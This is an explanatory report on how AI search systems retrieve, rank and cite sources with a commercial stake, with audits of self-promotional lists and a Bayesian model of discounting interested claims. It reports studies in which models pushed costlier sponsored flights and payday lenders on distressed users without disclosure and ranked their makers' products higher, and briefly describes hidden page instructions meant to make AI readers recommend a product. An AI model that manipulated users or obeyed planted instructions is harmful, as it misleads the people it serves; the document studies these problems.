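# Teaching retrieval-augmented models to discount sources with a stake in the claim

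## Retrieval, citation and interested sources

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives documents from a search and uses them to write its answer. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and company chatbots that search an internal archive. The search supplies facts that are newer or more specialised than the model's training data. It also lets the model add citations, which are links beside a sentence that readers can follow to check the claim.

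The same search also retrieves text by people who gain if readers believe it. Vendors publish lists of the best products with their own at the top, and manufacturers pay for studies of what they sell. A model that accepted all this text uncritically would repeat advertising as fact, but discarding it all would make the model's answers worse, because much of it is true and some of the facts appear nowhere else. Shoppers deal with this by asking who is talking and what they want, but a model has difficulty even before that step because of how the text reaches it.

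### From a question to a cited answer

When someone asks which air purifier removes the most smoke, many systems first decide whether to search. In an audit of mental-health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 requests to each of three models. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of them, Google's gemini-3.5-flash for 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, for all of them. A model that doesn't search has no retrieved documents to weigh and must rely on what it learned in training.

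If the model searches, it writes its own queries. Google's guide for website owners calls this "query fan-out": a question about a weedy lawn might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The purifier question might become "best air purifier wildfire smoke 2026" and "purifier smoke test results", perhaps with a brand name in one of them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, ran 651 questions about US home internet service through the small model GPT-5.4 nano with its search tool on. The model wrote about four queries per question, and 28% of the queries contained a brand the user had not mentioned. A query that names a brand is likely to return that brand's own pages, so a seller can have an advantage before the results are ranked.

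The next step is ranking. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment for such engines, follows a common arrangement: software cuts web pages into passages, a fast first search picks out candidates, and a second model (the reranker) scores each candidate's relevance to the query. A maker's page headed "Removes smoke fast" is as relevant to the purifier question as a laboratory's test report. The system then removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the question and favours recent or specialist sources, a step that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as context assembly.

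The selected passages go into the model's input with little information about their origin. The format in Anthropic's *Search results*, a page of documentation for developers, requires a source (a web address or other identifier), a title and the text. It has no field for the author, the funder or what either of them gains. A model can often guess from a web address that a page belongs to the manufacturer, but it has much less evidence to tell it when a blogger earns a commission on each purifier sold.

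Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. The small ChatGPT model that Chen and Koudas replayed consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three, all from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Among pages of equal rank, a brand's own page had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, while comparison pages had about a third of the usual odds and Reddit threads slightly less. These are associations from one small model in one market, and the preference for brands' own pages is not clearly a mistake. An internet provider's own site is the right place to look up its prices but a poor place to find out which provider is best, and the figures do not separate these two uses.

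### What a citation establishes

The usual test of a citation is whether the linked page supports the sentence. Suppose a model answers "This purifier removes more smoke than any other" and links to the manufacturer's site, where the same sentence appears. The citation passes the test, but the reader has only the manufacturer's word for the claim.

Early models that cited their sources already had this problem. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page it found through Google Search. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but untrue. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular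 misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

Menick and colleagues gave two reasons, and both apply to purifiers. First, the system passed documents to the model regardless of their source. Second, a system that must quote can only give answers that somebody has written down. Nobody publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes wings grow, so the model had nothing to cite for the true answer. Similarly, a manufacturer will announce that its purifier is the best on the market, but hardly anyone publishes denials for individual products.

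Attributing a claim to its source solves part of this problem. "The maker says its purifier removes the most smoke" is true, and the maker's page is the ideal citation for it. But the user asked which purifier removes the most smoke, and the attributed statement doesn't answer that question.

Faithful quotation and good sourcing are also separate skills, so fixing every misquotation would leave a model's choice of sources about as it was. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked against human annotators, to score 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models. They scored whether the sentence reflected the cited page, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the page's purpose (to promote, say, or to inform) fitted the question. Of these citations, 30.6% misrepresented the page and 27.1% used an unsuitable type of source.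 GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of its citations but chose unsuitable ones in only 8.0%, while Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% and chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%.

Readers also cannot detect the problem from the answer alone. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, most of which did not support the sentences citing them.

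Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested the point more systematically. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs examined answers from an Icelandic public information service before a referendum on EU accession talks. They objected to at least one source in 65 of 187 web-search answers, mostly because they thought it untrustworthy. Those answers addressed the question about as often as the rest (90% against 93%). The gap in readability (73% against 83%) could be due to chance, though the sample was small enough to hide a real difference. The reviewers considered 47% of the answers with a source they objected to nearly ready to publish, against 81% of the others. A careful editor can therefore notice part of a problem that checks on fluency and relevance mostly miss.

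### Stake, interested source, independent source

This section covers one fault that can make a source untrustworthy, a stake in the claim, and not others such as partisanship or broken links. A *stake* is what the author or sponsor of a text gains or loses if readers believe a particular claim in it. A stake can be for or against the claim. An *interested source* has a stake in the claim at issue. An *independent source* has no stake in the claim and did not copy it from someone who has one.

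The word "claim" carries most of the weight in these definitions. A stake belongs to a pair, one source and one claim, so the same page can be interested in one line and disinterested in the next. Take an imaginary purifier, A, and the people who might write about it:

| Who writes | Claim | Stake in that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of A | The filter measures 40 by 30 cm | Almost none: a wrong figure brings returns and complaints |
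| Maker of A | A is the best purifier on the market | For |
| Maker of A | A is too weak for large rooms | Against: the admission costs sales |
| Maker of rival B | A's filter clogs within a month | For: buyers who leave A may choose B |
| Maker of rival B | A is quieter than B | Against |
| Newspaper reprinting A's press release | A removes the most smoke | None of its own, but the claim is the maker's, so the newspaper is not independent |
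| Consumer group that bought and tested A | A removes the most smoke | None: an independent source |

The rival's criticism is the easiest of these to misjudge because criticism looks independent. A system that only discounted praise would give it full weight.

Existing standards mostly work at a coarser level than the individual claim. Google's guidelines for the people who grade its search results, as Bruce Clay's *The Complete Guide to the Basics of Google’s E-E-A-T* quotes them, warn that a conflict of interest can make a website or its author untrustworthy. They contrast reviews by people who own a product with a manufacturer's "Our product is great!" This is sound advice about reviews, but applied to the manufacturer's whole site, it would also rule out the filter dimensions. Seo and colleagues object that earlier work treats source quality as a fixed property of a page, when the same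 page can suit one question and not another, so they score how well a source matches the question and its subject. That score still doesn't separate the claims within a page, and a single answer about purifiers may take both the dimensions and the boast from the same page.

The boast may still be true, since one purifier presumably is the best on the market and its maker will say so too. A stake justifies a *discount*, a reduction in how far the claim moves the reader's belief, and the size of that discount has to be calculated for each case.

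### Competence, reputation and planted instructions

An author's stake in a claim is easily confused with *competence*, which is whether the author knows if the claim is true. The maker of an air purifier knows more about its fan and filter than anyone else, but still has a stake in what is said about it. An owner on a forum may have nothing to gain, but without a particle counter she can only report that the room smelled better. Ignorant authors err in every direction, so their mistakes partly cancel when there are enough of them, whereas a hundred resellers of the same purifier will all tend to err in its favor.

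*Reputation* usually attaches to a whole website. In the Icelandic study, reviewers raised eight objections to the news portal Vísir, even though 61% of the public rate it as politically independent. Einarsson and colleagues found that every complaint of untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public rather than the newsroom's own reporting. A respected news site's reputation can mislead in the same way when an article is sponsored. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because an obscure hobbyist's page has no reputation but may well have no stake in the claim.

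Sellers can also use *planted instructions*, such as a line hidden in white type on a white background that tells any AI system reading the page to recommend purifier A. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, points out that helpful rewriting and hidden commands reach the model through the same channel, since both change the text it takes in. He would distinguish them by truthfulness, disclosure, whether the rewrite preserves the meaning, and the absence of hidden instructions. A system can give partial weight to "A removes the most smoke" because it is testimony, which is true or false and can be believed to some degree. It should give no weight to "Recommend A", whoever wrote it, because an instruction is neither true nor false and half-obeying it makes no sense. Defences against such attacks belong to computer security, and a model that resisted every attack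 could still trust an honest advertisement far too much.

### Where a source's weight can change

A developer can discount an interested source at four points in the pipeline: the ranking, the labels on the passages, the model's reading of them, and the choice of citation.

Ranking is the most powerful place to discount interested sources, and the crudest. Seo and colleagues found that 96% of the variation they measured in source suitability lay between companies, and very little between models of the same company. They infer that the search system largely determines source quality, which is plausible, though companies differ in more than their search systems. Whether a page gets into the model's input at all matters more than its place in the list, which has less effect than raw figures suggest. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found that a GPT-5.4 agent cited 85.1% of the documents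 it first encountered in first place and 42.8% of those it first encountered in fifth. But when they swapped two documents that supported the same fact, keeping everything else fixed, the citation rate moved by 7.9 percentage points in one experiment and not at all in another. So moving the maker's page down a few places may achieve little, while removing it means the user doesn't get the filter dimensions.

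Labeling keeps a page in the retrieved results and gives the model more information about it. The standard format has no field for a source's stake in a claim, so a developer has to write "published by the manufacturer" into the title or the text. The publisher's name alone is probably not enough. Chen and Koudas gave two models fixed product descriptions and outside excerpts, and revealed or masked the publishers' names. For ChatGPT's model, revealing the names shifted the product rankings only 1.3 times as much as running an identical prompt twice. For Gemini's, it shifted them 1.6 times as much.

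Of the four, only the model's reading lets the system treat two claims on one page differently, as the definition of a stake requires. Developers can influence it through instructions or training. Instructions are easy to add, but the Icelandic results give little reason to rely on them, at least for steering a model towards better sites. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose from 12% to 21%.

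A model often has a choice of which source to cite. In 125 of the 129 searches that Selvam and Ghosh collected, at least two documents from the same search call supported the same required fact, so the model could often have cited either without losing accuracy. These were everyday factual questions, such as how long a passport must remain valid, and a question about "the best purifier" will offer fewer such pairs. Irrelevant features such as formatting currently affect the choice. Rewriting a document with headings and lists, without changing its facts, added half a citation per answer to an average of about 2.7.

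Changing only the citation can also do harm. A citation gives the reader a page to check, but the model may have taken the claim from a different one. If a system took "removes the most smoke" from the maker's page but cited a consumer group's page that repeats the line, the claim would have no more support than before, and the reader could no longer see that it came from the maker.

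## How commercial text reaches AI answers, and how often

Some of the pages a search retrieves exist because a company wanted an AI system to cite them. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, uses the term *generative engine optimization* (GEO) for tracking how a brand appears in AI answers and trying to get it cited and recommended more often. This builds on search engine optimization, the older practice of getting pages to rank high in Google. GEO includes honest work, such as listing a filter's dimensions in a clear table, but also pages that present a seller's opinion as a neutral comparison.

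### Writing pages for models to cite

Kumar works at Ranqo, which sells this service, and describes the company's process. Software sends buyers' questions to five AI engines and records which answers leave out the client. For those questions, one AI agent plans an article, another drafts it, another rewrites the draft to sound more natural, and another proposes edits meant to attract citations. Search-based models therefore retrieve some text that other models generated to attract citations.

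Kumar leaves open whether these articles work, and much of the usual advice seems to have little effect. Chen and Koudas tracked citations of pages about US home internet for 90 days. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within the same website, pages with a block received 3.4% fewer, a gap that chance could explain. Heavily cited websites use such blocks more often. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models rank five product pages, and rewrote one page in styles meant to appeal to AI systems without changing its facts. The rewrites changed its rank by about 0.02 of a position.

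Chen and Koudas found that a page received 14.1% more citations than other pages on its site for each standard deviation by which its title better matched the questions people ask. This is an association, but if it is causal, it would help explain the success of the *self-promotional list*, a "best products" page whose publisher ranks its own product, usually first. A title like "Best air purifiers for smoke" repeats a buyer's question almost word for word.

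In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Ray adds that these pages used to have little competition because most companies were uncomfortable showing human readers anything so openly biased. She found 184 such lists from 146 brands in her data on Google's AI Overviews, with a surge in new ones in 2025. The surge may look steeper than it was, because her sample includes only lists that still appeared in her 2026 data.

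### Who owns the cited pages

Most audits group citations by who owns the cited website. Kumar tracked 102 brands on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok between March and May 2026. Of the 149,912 citations he collected from prompts where an engine had named the tracked brand, 2.9% pointed to that brand's own domain and 75.2% pointed to other companies' sites, including competitors'.

Kumar's audit shows that commercial websites supply most of the citations in his sample, but it doesn't show how many of the cited claims serve the people who made them. The 2.9% figure leaves out some interested sources. If the tracked brand is purifier A, a page by the maker of purifier B that ranks B first is counted in the 75.2% instead. But 75.2% isn't the share of interested sources either, because an answer may cite a company's page only for the size of a filter.

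Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, asked LLMs about companies in twelve languages, mostly Northern and Central European. Of the 131,512 citations, 17.6% were to websites associated with the brand in question. That is six times Kumar's figure, but Żatuchin's prompts were about brands, for which a company's own site is a natural source, while Kumar's mostly asked for products without naming any.

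Żatuchin's November 2026 revision also shows how fragile such counts are. He withdrew an earlier figure of 14.3% because he could not reproduce it. Gemini often links through a Google redirect address that hides the destination, and correcting for this raised the number of Gemini citations of company sites in his data from 1 to 1,477. He warns against treating the remaining 82.4% of citations as independent, because that group is everything his classifier did not match to the brand.

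For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), Zhen, Liu and colleagues put 614 questions, three times each, to the web and app versions of four Chinese AI services: Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. Brand and corporate sites received 12.9% of the 159,423 citations that the team could classify, compared with 28.8% for news media, 24.1% for industry portals and 16.4% for social media. Shopping sites, which also have something to sell, were counted separately and received 7.6%.

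These figures fit an earlier finding that AI search draws more on third-party media than on pages that brands own. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Google with a search-enabled GPT model on 1,000 requests such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". They sorted websites into brand, social and "earned" (media, review and comparison sites). In the United States, earned sites supplied 92.1% of the model's sources on consumer electronics, 81.9% on cars and 72.7% on software. For Google, the earned share was about 45% on both cars and software.

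AI search's preference for third-party media does not hold for every engine and question. A year later, Chen and Koudas, from the same University of Toronto group, found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations on home internet went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's and 7% of Perplexity's. Many of their questions were about prices, equipment and customer support, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues had asked only for rankings. The models had also changed between the two studies.

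Third-party ownership is also weak evidence that a source has no stake in a claim. A comparison site that earns a commission on each sale counts as earned media, and so does a newspaper that reprints a press release. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which a short promotional snippet on a user-written site was often enough to change what an AI agent recommended. An audit that classifies sources by domain would label that snippet "Reddit" or "community".

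### Counting self-promotional lists

Audits of self-promotional lists come closer to measuring a publisher's stake in a claim, because they look at what the publisher says about itself. Ranked "best of" lists are common, making up 21% of all citations in Kumar's data.

Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* is the largest count of self-promotion among them, covering 18,084 questions about software on Google Search and five AI platforms. Most of the questions asked for alternatives to a product or compared products. Depending on the platform, 34% to 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection, so a system usually has to detect it some other way. The self-promotional share ranged from 12% in one software category to 76% in another, so any single average is a poor guide.

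*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Wells works for Peec, which sells AI search analytics, and tracked a fixed set of software prompts on six platforms from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% of the 232,000 citations went to self-promotional lists. The rate was 3.6% on ChatGPT, 10.3% on Google's AI Mode and 10.4% on Perplexity.

Wells presents the 11% as a share of citations in AI search, but the sample was the 1,000 most-retrieved lists of each week. The figure therefore seems to be a share of citations of popular lists, which excludes news articles, manuals and all other sources. This sampling may also explain part of the gap with Minuttia and Convex Works, who found that self-promotional lists generally come from smaller websites. A sample of the most popular lists would contain fewer of them.

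Wells flagged a list when the website's name matched a product that the list promoted. This catches a Zapier list on zapier.com but misses a list that a company places on someone else's site.

| Audit | What 100% stands for | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Citations from prompts on which an engine named the tracked brand | The brand's own domain | 2.9% |
| Kumar | The same citations | Other companies' sites | 75.2% |
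| Żatuchin | Citations in answers about brands | Sites associated with the brand | 17.6% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Citations on four Chinese platforms | Any brand or corporate site | 12.9% |
| Chen and Koudas | ChatGPT's citations on US home internet | Any provider's site | 64% |
| Minuttia and Convex Works | Cited lists about software | Self-promotional lists | 34% to 47% |
| Wells | Citations of much-retrieved software lists | Self-promotional lists | About 11% |

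The percentages have different bases, so averaging or ranking them would be misleading, but they can be roughly converted to shares of all citations. If lists make up 21% of all citations, as in Kumar's data, and 34% to 47% of those are self-promotional, self-promotional lists receive about 7% to 10% of all citations. Using Wells's 11% instead of that range gives a little over 2%. The calculation mixes different brands, questions and months, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Self-promotional lists are probably a small minority of all citations, but a much larger share when people ask which software to buy.

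The trend is also uncertain. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, based on more than two million citations, reports that citations of lists fell by 30% in a month. Wells found no sustained decline in the self-promotional share over twelve weeks. Both findings can be right if engines cite fewer lists overall but the self-promotional share of those lists stays the same.

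Most of the people who publish these figures have something to sell. Peec sells analytics, Seer is an agency, and Ray has clients whose search traffic she helps to recover. The more academic-looking audits also have commercial ties. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops brand-monitoring tools, and Zhen and colleagues work for the company behind Aidso, the tool that collected their data. All of them gain if readers believe that AI answers matter to business and can be measured. They gain much less from any particular percentage, so their counts deserve more trust than their claims about how important the counts are. The university groups in Toronto and Milan provide a partial check, although Chen and Koudas's questions were written for organisations that use a monitoring platform the authors run.

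### Cited, named or recommended

An AI answer may cite a company's self-promotional list without recommending the company. Ray used Claude to pull Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" from a database run by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. She took answers from three dates between April and June 2026, and 80 of the queries produced an Overview. These Overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) the Overview did not recommend the list's publisher.

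Pylon, for instance, ranks itself first in its list of help desk programs. Google cited the list and recommended three other programs on it: Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout.

Ray infers that Google has changed how it treats such lists and now recommends brands that many other sites talk about. Her examples fit the claim about recommendations, but 69% is weak evidence of a change, because she has no earlier answers to compare with. An answer that names five products must also leave out most of a list of fifteen, whoever wrote the list. A better test would measure how often Google drops the top choice of a list whose publisher sells nothing.

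If Google does use the lists this way, the practice is partly sensible. Pylon competes with Zendesk and has a reason not to recommend it, so its inclusion of Zendesk deserves more weight than its praise of itself. It doesn't deserve much more, because naming famous rivals does a company little harm and makes its list look credible.

An experiment by Ahrefs shows that the tactic can also succeed. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) reports that the company published 34 pages promoting either its new conference or its established software. Between February and May 2026, it collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, and tracked the results with a tool it sells.

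Ahrefs' pages mattered most for the conference, which few other sources discussed. The conference appeared for the first time in 72 combinations of question and assistant, and 82% of those new mentions came in answers that cited one of the pages, compared with 6% of new mentions for the software. For one query, Copilot went from almost never naming the conference to naming it in 65% of its answers in May, while ChatGPT never named it. Ahrefs tracked no comparable conference without such pages, so ordinary publicity may account for some of the rise.

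Even here, 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference did not mention the conference, compared with 11% for the well-known software. When an assistant retrieved a conference page but did not cite it, 74% of the answers left the conference out. The pages were on five websites, and Wells's method of matching names would have missed all but ahrefs.com.

Conversely, answers sometimes name brands for which they cite no evidence. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT brought up a brand the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand in 46% of cases. Some of these names probably come from the model's memory, and others may come from pages it read but did not cite. Monaco and colleagues put 80 Italian shopping questions to three engines and checked brand mentions against the returned sources. For 36.2% of the mentions, the brand's name appeared only on third-party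 pages, so counting citations to the brand's own site would have missed them.

An answer can also name a brand without recommending it, as "A is too weak for large rooms" does with purifier A. Kumar found that an engine's description of a brand switched between positive and negative about 6.7 times as often between runs as the brand appeared or disappeared. A single run may therefore give a fair idea of which brands an engine names but a poor idea of which it describes positively.

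An audit of commercial influence thus needs at least four separate counts: which pages the system retrieved, which it cited, which products the answer named and which it recommended. Counting only citations would make Pylon's list look like a success for Pylon, while counting only recommendations would hide that a competitor's marketing page helped supply the shortlist. Many brands can drop out between these stages. On the Chinese platforms, only 8.3% of the brands in cited pages appeared in the answer.

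### When the operator has the stake

The operator, the company that runs an assistant and writes its standing instructions, can have its own stake in the answers. Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad next to an answer need not affect it, but researchers have tested a more troubling arrangement in which the operator's instructions nudge the model towards sponsors.

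In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and a choice between two flights, with the sponsor's costing almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Rates varied widely, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 83% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 28%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and a flight with a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%.

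In another test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those their replies did not clearly identify it as sponsored. In the harshest test, the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These last counts come from a keyword search, which would also count a warning against a lender as promotion. A check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than two percentage points.

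Most of the effect on flights disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The open-weight models then recommended the sponsored flight in 1.0% of trials, and the OpenAI models in none. The models evidently could compare the two flights, and the nudge worked mainly when nothing in the conversation made them set out the prices side by side. But the request protects only users who think to make it, and someone in financial distress who needs a loan may not.

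These rates are not a reliable guide to the leading models of late 2026, because most of the models that Maier and colleagues tested were small or old. The results are also sensitive to how the answers are graded. In the team's first attempt, the grading model reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%.

A company that makes models also has a stake in which model people choose, even if no sponsor is paying it. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. The tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models.

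That is a small bias, equivalent to moving up one place in every five rankings. Ordinary benchmark errors would not favour each company in its own model's rankings. The cause could be deliberate training, or training data that contains more text about the maker's products. In either case, the preference need not come from any retrieved page, so labelling each page with its publisher would not expose it.

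## Deciding how much to discount a claim

We can call a model too trusting or too suspicious only if there is a correct level of trust to compare it with. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, provides one. It needs two numbers about a source: how likely the source was to make the claim if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks purifier A is as likely to work as not. An independent tester would report "it works" with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, because tests sometimes go wrong. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, here 4. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

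odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Even odds are 1 to 1, so the tester's report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

The maker of A would announce "it works" with probability 0.98 if it does and 0.90 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.09, so the announcement raises the reader's probability that A works by just 2 percentage points, to 0.52. The same words from the tester raise it by 30 points, so the discount on the maker's claim is 28 points.

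When the purifier works, the maker is more likely than the tester to say so. But the maker would probably say so even if it didn't work, so the announcement is only weak evidence for the claim. It still makes the claim slightly more likely to be true. A reader who already knew that nine in ten purifiers work would raise their probability that this one works from 0.90 to 0.91 after hearing the maker's announcement. A model that told this reader to doubt the claim would be discounting the announcement too much.

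These probabilities are invented, but data can put limits on real ones. Minuttia and Convex Works found that 87% of the self-promotional lists in their sample ranked the publisher's product first. Imagine ten software companies, all equally likely to publish such a list, one of which makes the best product. Even if the best company always ranks itself first, the other nine must do so about 86% of the time for the overall rate to be 87%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.17. Learning that a company ranks itself first therefore raises the chance that its product is the best from 10% to at most 11.5%.

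The same maker can have a very different ratio for another claim. The probability that it says the filter measures 40 by 30 cm might be 0.95 if that is true and 0.01 if it is false, because a wrong size leads to returns. The ratio is then 95, which is enough to raise a reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.99.

### Admissions against interest

Few makers would volunteer that their purifier is too weak for large rooms. Suppose the maker of A would admit this with probability 0.10 if it is true and, because hardly anyone invents a fault in their own product, only 0.005 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 20, so the admission moves an undecided reader further than the tester's praise did. The rarity of such admissions doesn't matter, because only the ratio enters the formula.

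| Speaker and statement | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: "A works" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Maker: "A works" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Maker: "A is too weak for large rooms" | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.95 |
| The same admission, from a maker that also sells a larger model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.67 |

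The admission in the last row is weak evidence because the company sells a larger, more expensive purifier and gains if readers decide that A is too small. Other admissions do the speaker too little harm to be strong evidence, as when Pylon names famous rivals in a list that ranks Pylon first. A model therefore has to estimate what the speaker would lose if readers believed the particular statement, and a negative tone is a poor guide to that.

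An admission also supports only the claim it makes. If models treated a page as generally honest because it contained one admission, sellers would soon add a harmless admission to every page.

### Ten copies of one press release

Suppose ten websites reprint the maker's announcement. A model that treated each website as an independent tester would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and reach more than a million to one. A model that treated the reprints as ten separate statements by the maker would multiply the odds by 1.09 ten times and reach a belief of 0.70. Both are wrong if the websites print every press release they receive. In that case, once the press release exists, the reprints are equally likely whether or not A works, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.52.

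A copy is better evidence when the copier has checked the claim. An editor who tries the purifier first might publish the release with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the reader's probability that it works to 0.69. Ten editors who each ran a separate test would contribute ten such ratios. The number of websites is the same whether or not the editors ran tests, so a model needs information about how the text got there. Algorithms that infer reliability from agreement between sources face the same problem.

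It is harder to decide how much weight to give ten resellers who each write their own praise. They haven't copied one another, but they share a stake in the claim, and if they all worked from the maker's brochure, they add very little evidence.

### Deriving the probabilities from motives

The likelihoods so far have been assumptions. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive them from what the speaker wants. Their model describes *motivational vigilance*, adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. It has three steps.

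The first step defines what the speaker is after. If the listener takes an action *a*, such as buying A, the listener gets a reward R_L and the speaker gets a reward R_S. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

The number λ measures how benevolent the speaker is, from 0 (cares only about personal gain) to 1 (cares only about the listener).

Next, the speaker chooses what to say. For each possible utterance *u*, the speaker considers how likely a naive listener would be to take each action after hearing it, written π(a | u), and favours utterances that lead to a high joint reward:

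P(u) ∝ exp[β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u)]

The sum runs over all the actions. The number β sets how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance.

In the third step, a vigilant listener reasons backwards from the utterance to the quality of the product:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

This applies Bayes' rule again, with the likelihood taken from the second step. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's reward or benevolence averages over the possibilities.

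For example, suppose a reader is choosing between A, which is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad, and a safe alternative worth 0.5. A blogger can recommend either, and a naive reader follows the advice 90% of the time. Let β be 5, let the commission on A be worth 1 to the blogger, and let the blogger weigh their own interest and the reader's equally (λ = 0.5). If A is good, buying it has a joint reward of 1, compared with 0.25 for the alternative, and the blogger recommends A with probability 0.95. If A is bad, the joint rewards are 0.5 and 0.25, and the blogger still recommends A with probability 0.73. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.3, so an undecided reader's probability that A is good rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Without the commission, it would have risen to 0.73.

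| Blogger's benevolence (λ) | Reader's belief without a commission | Reader's belief with a commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A commission makes no difference if the blogger cares only about the reader, and a purely selfish blogger's recommendation does not change belief. Oktar and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

People reason roughly this way. In a follow-up by the same team, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 Americans judged recommendations for a credit card, a house and a medical treatment. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner, with a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations aren't decisive, because a cruder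 rule (benevolence minus incentive) explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, about the same as the model's 31.7%.

The second experiment distinguished the model from the crude rule. The researchers told 555 people about incentives that also served the listener, such as a referral bonus split equally between adviser and buyer. Larger incentives raised trust, as the model predicts. The model's correlations were 0.96 in all three stories, while the crude rule's were negative. The researchers had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the adviser's and listener's rewards were linked, so the result describes people who did.

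Shared rewards also explain why readers can believe even an entirely selfish maker about the filter's dimensions.

People also discount more than the basic model allows. In the 2024 experiment, with 77 participants, ratings of a card fell below the neutral midpoint when a stranger recommended it in return for a bonus. Participants may have over-discounted the recommendation, or they may have sensibly guessed that a card is bad if it takes a $1,000 bonus to promote it. In the second case, the incentive itself is evidence about the product.

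Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the equations into a benchmark for language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They asked each model how benevolent a speaker was and how attractive the incentive was, put these ratings into the formula, and compared the result with the model's own opinion of the product. Several models' opinions were close to the formula's result in short invented scenarios, but the match was much worse on real YouTube sponsorships.

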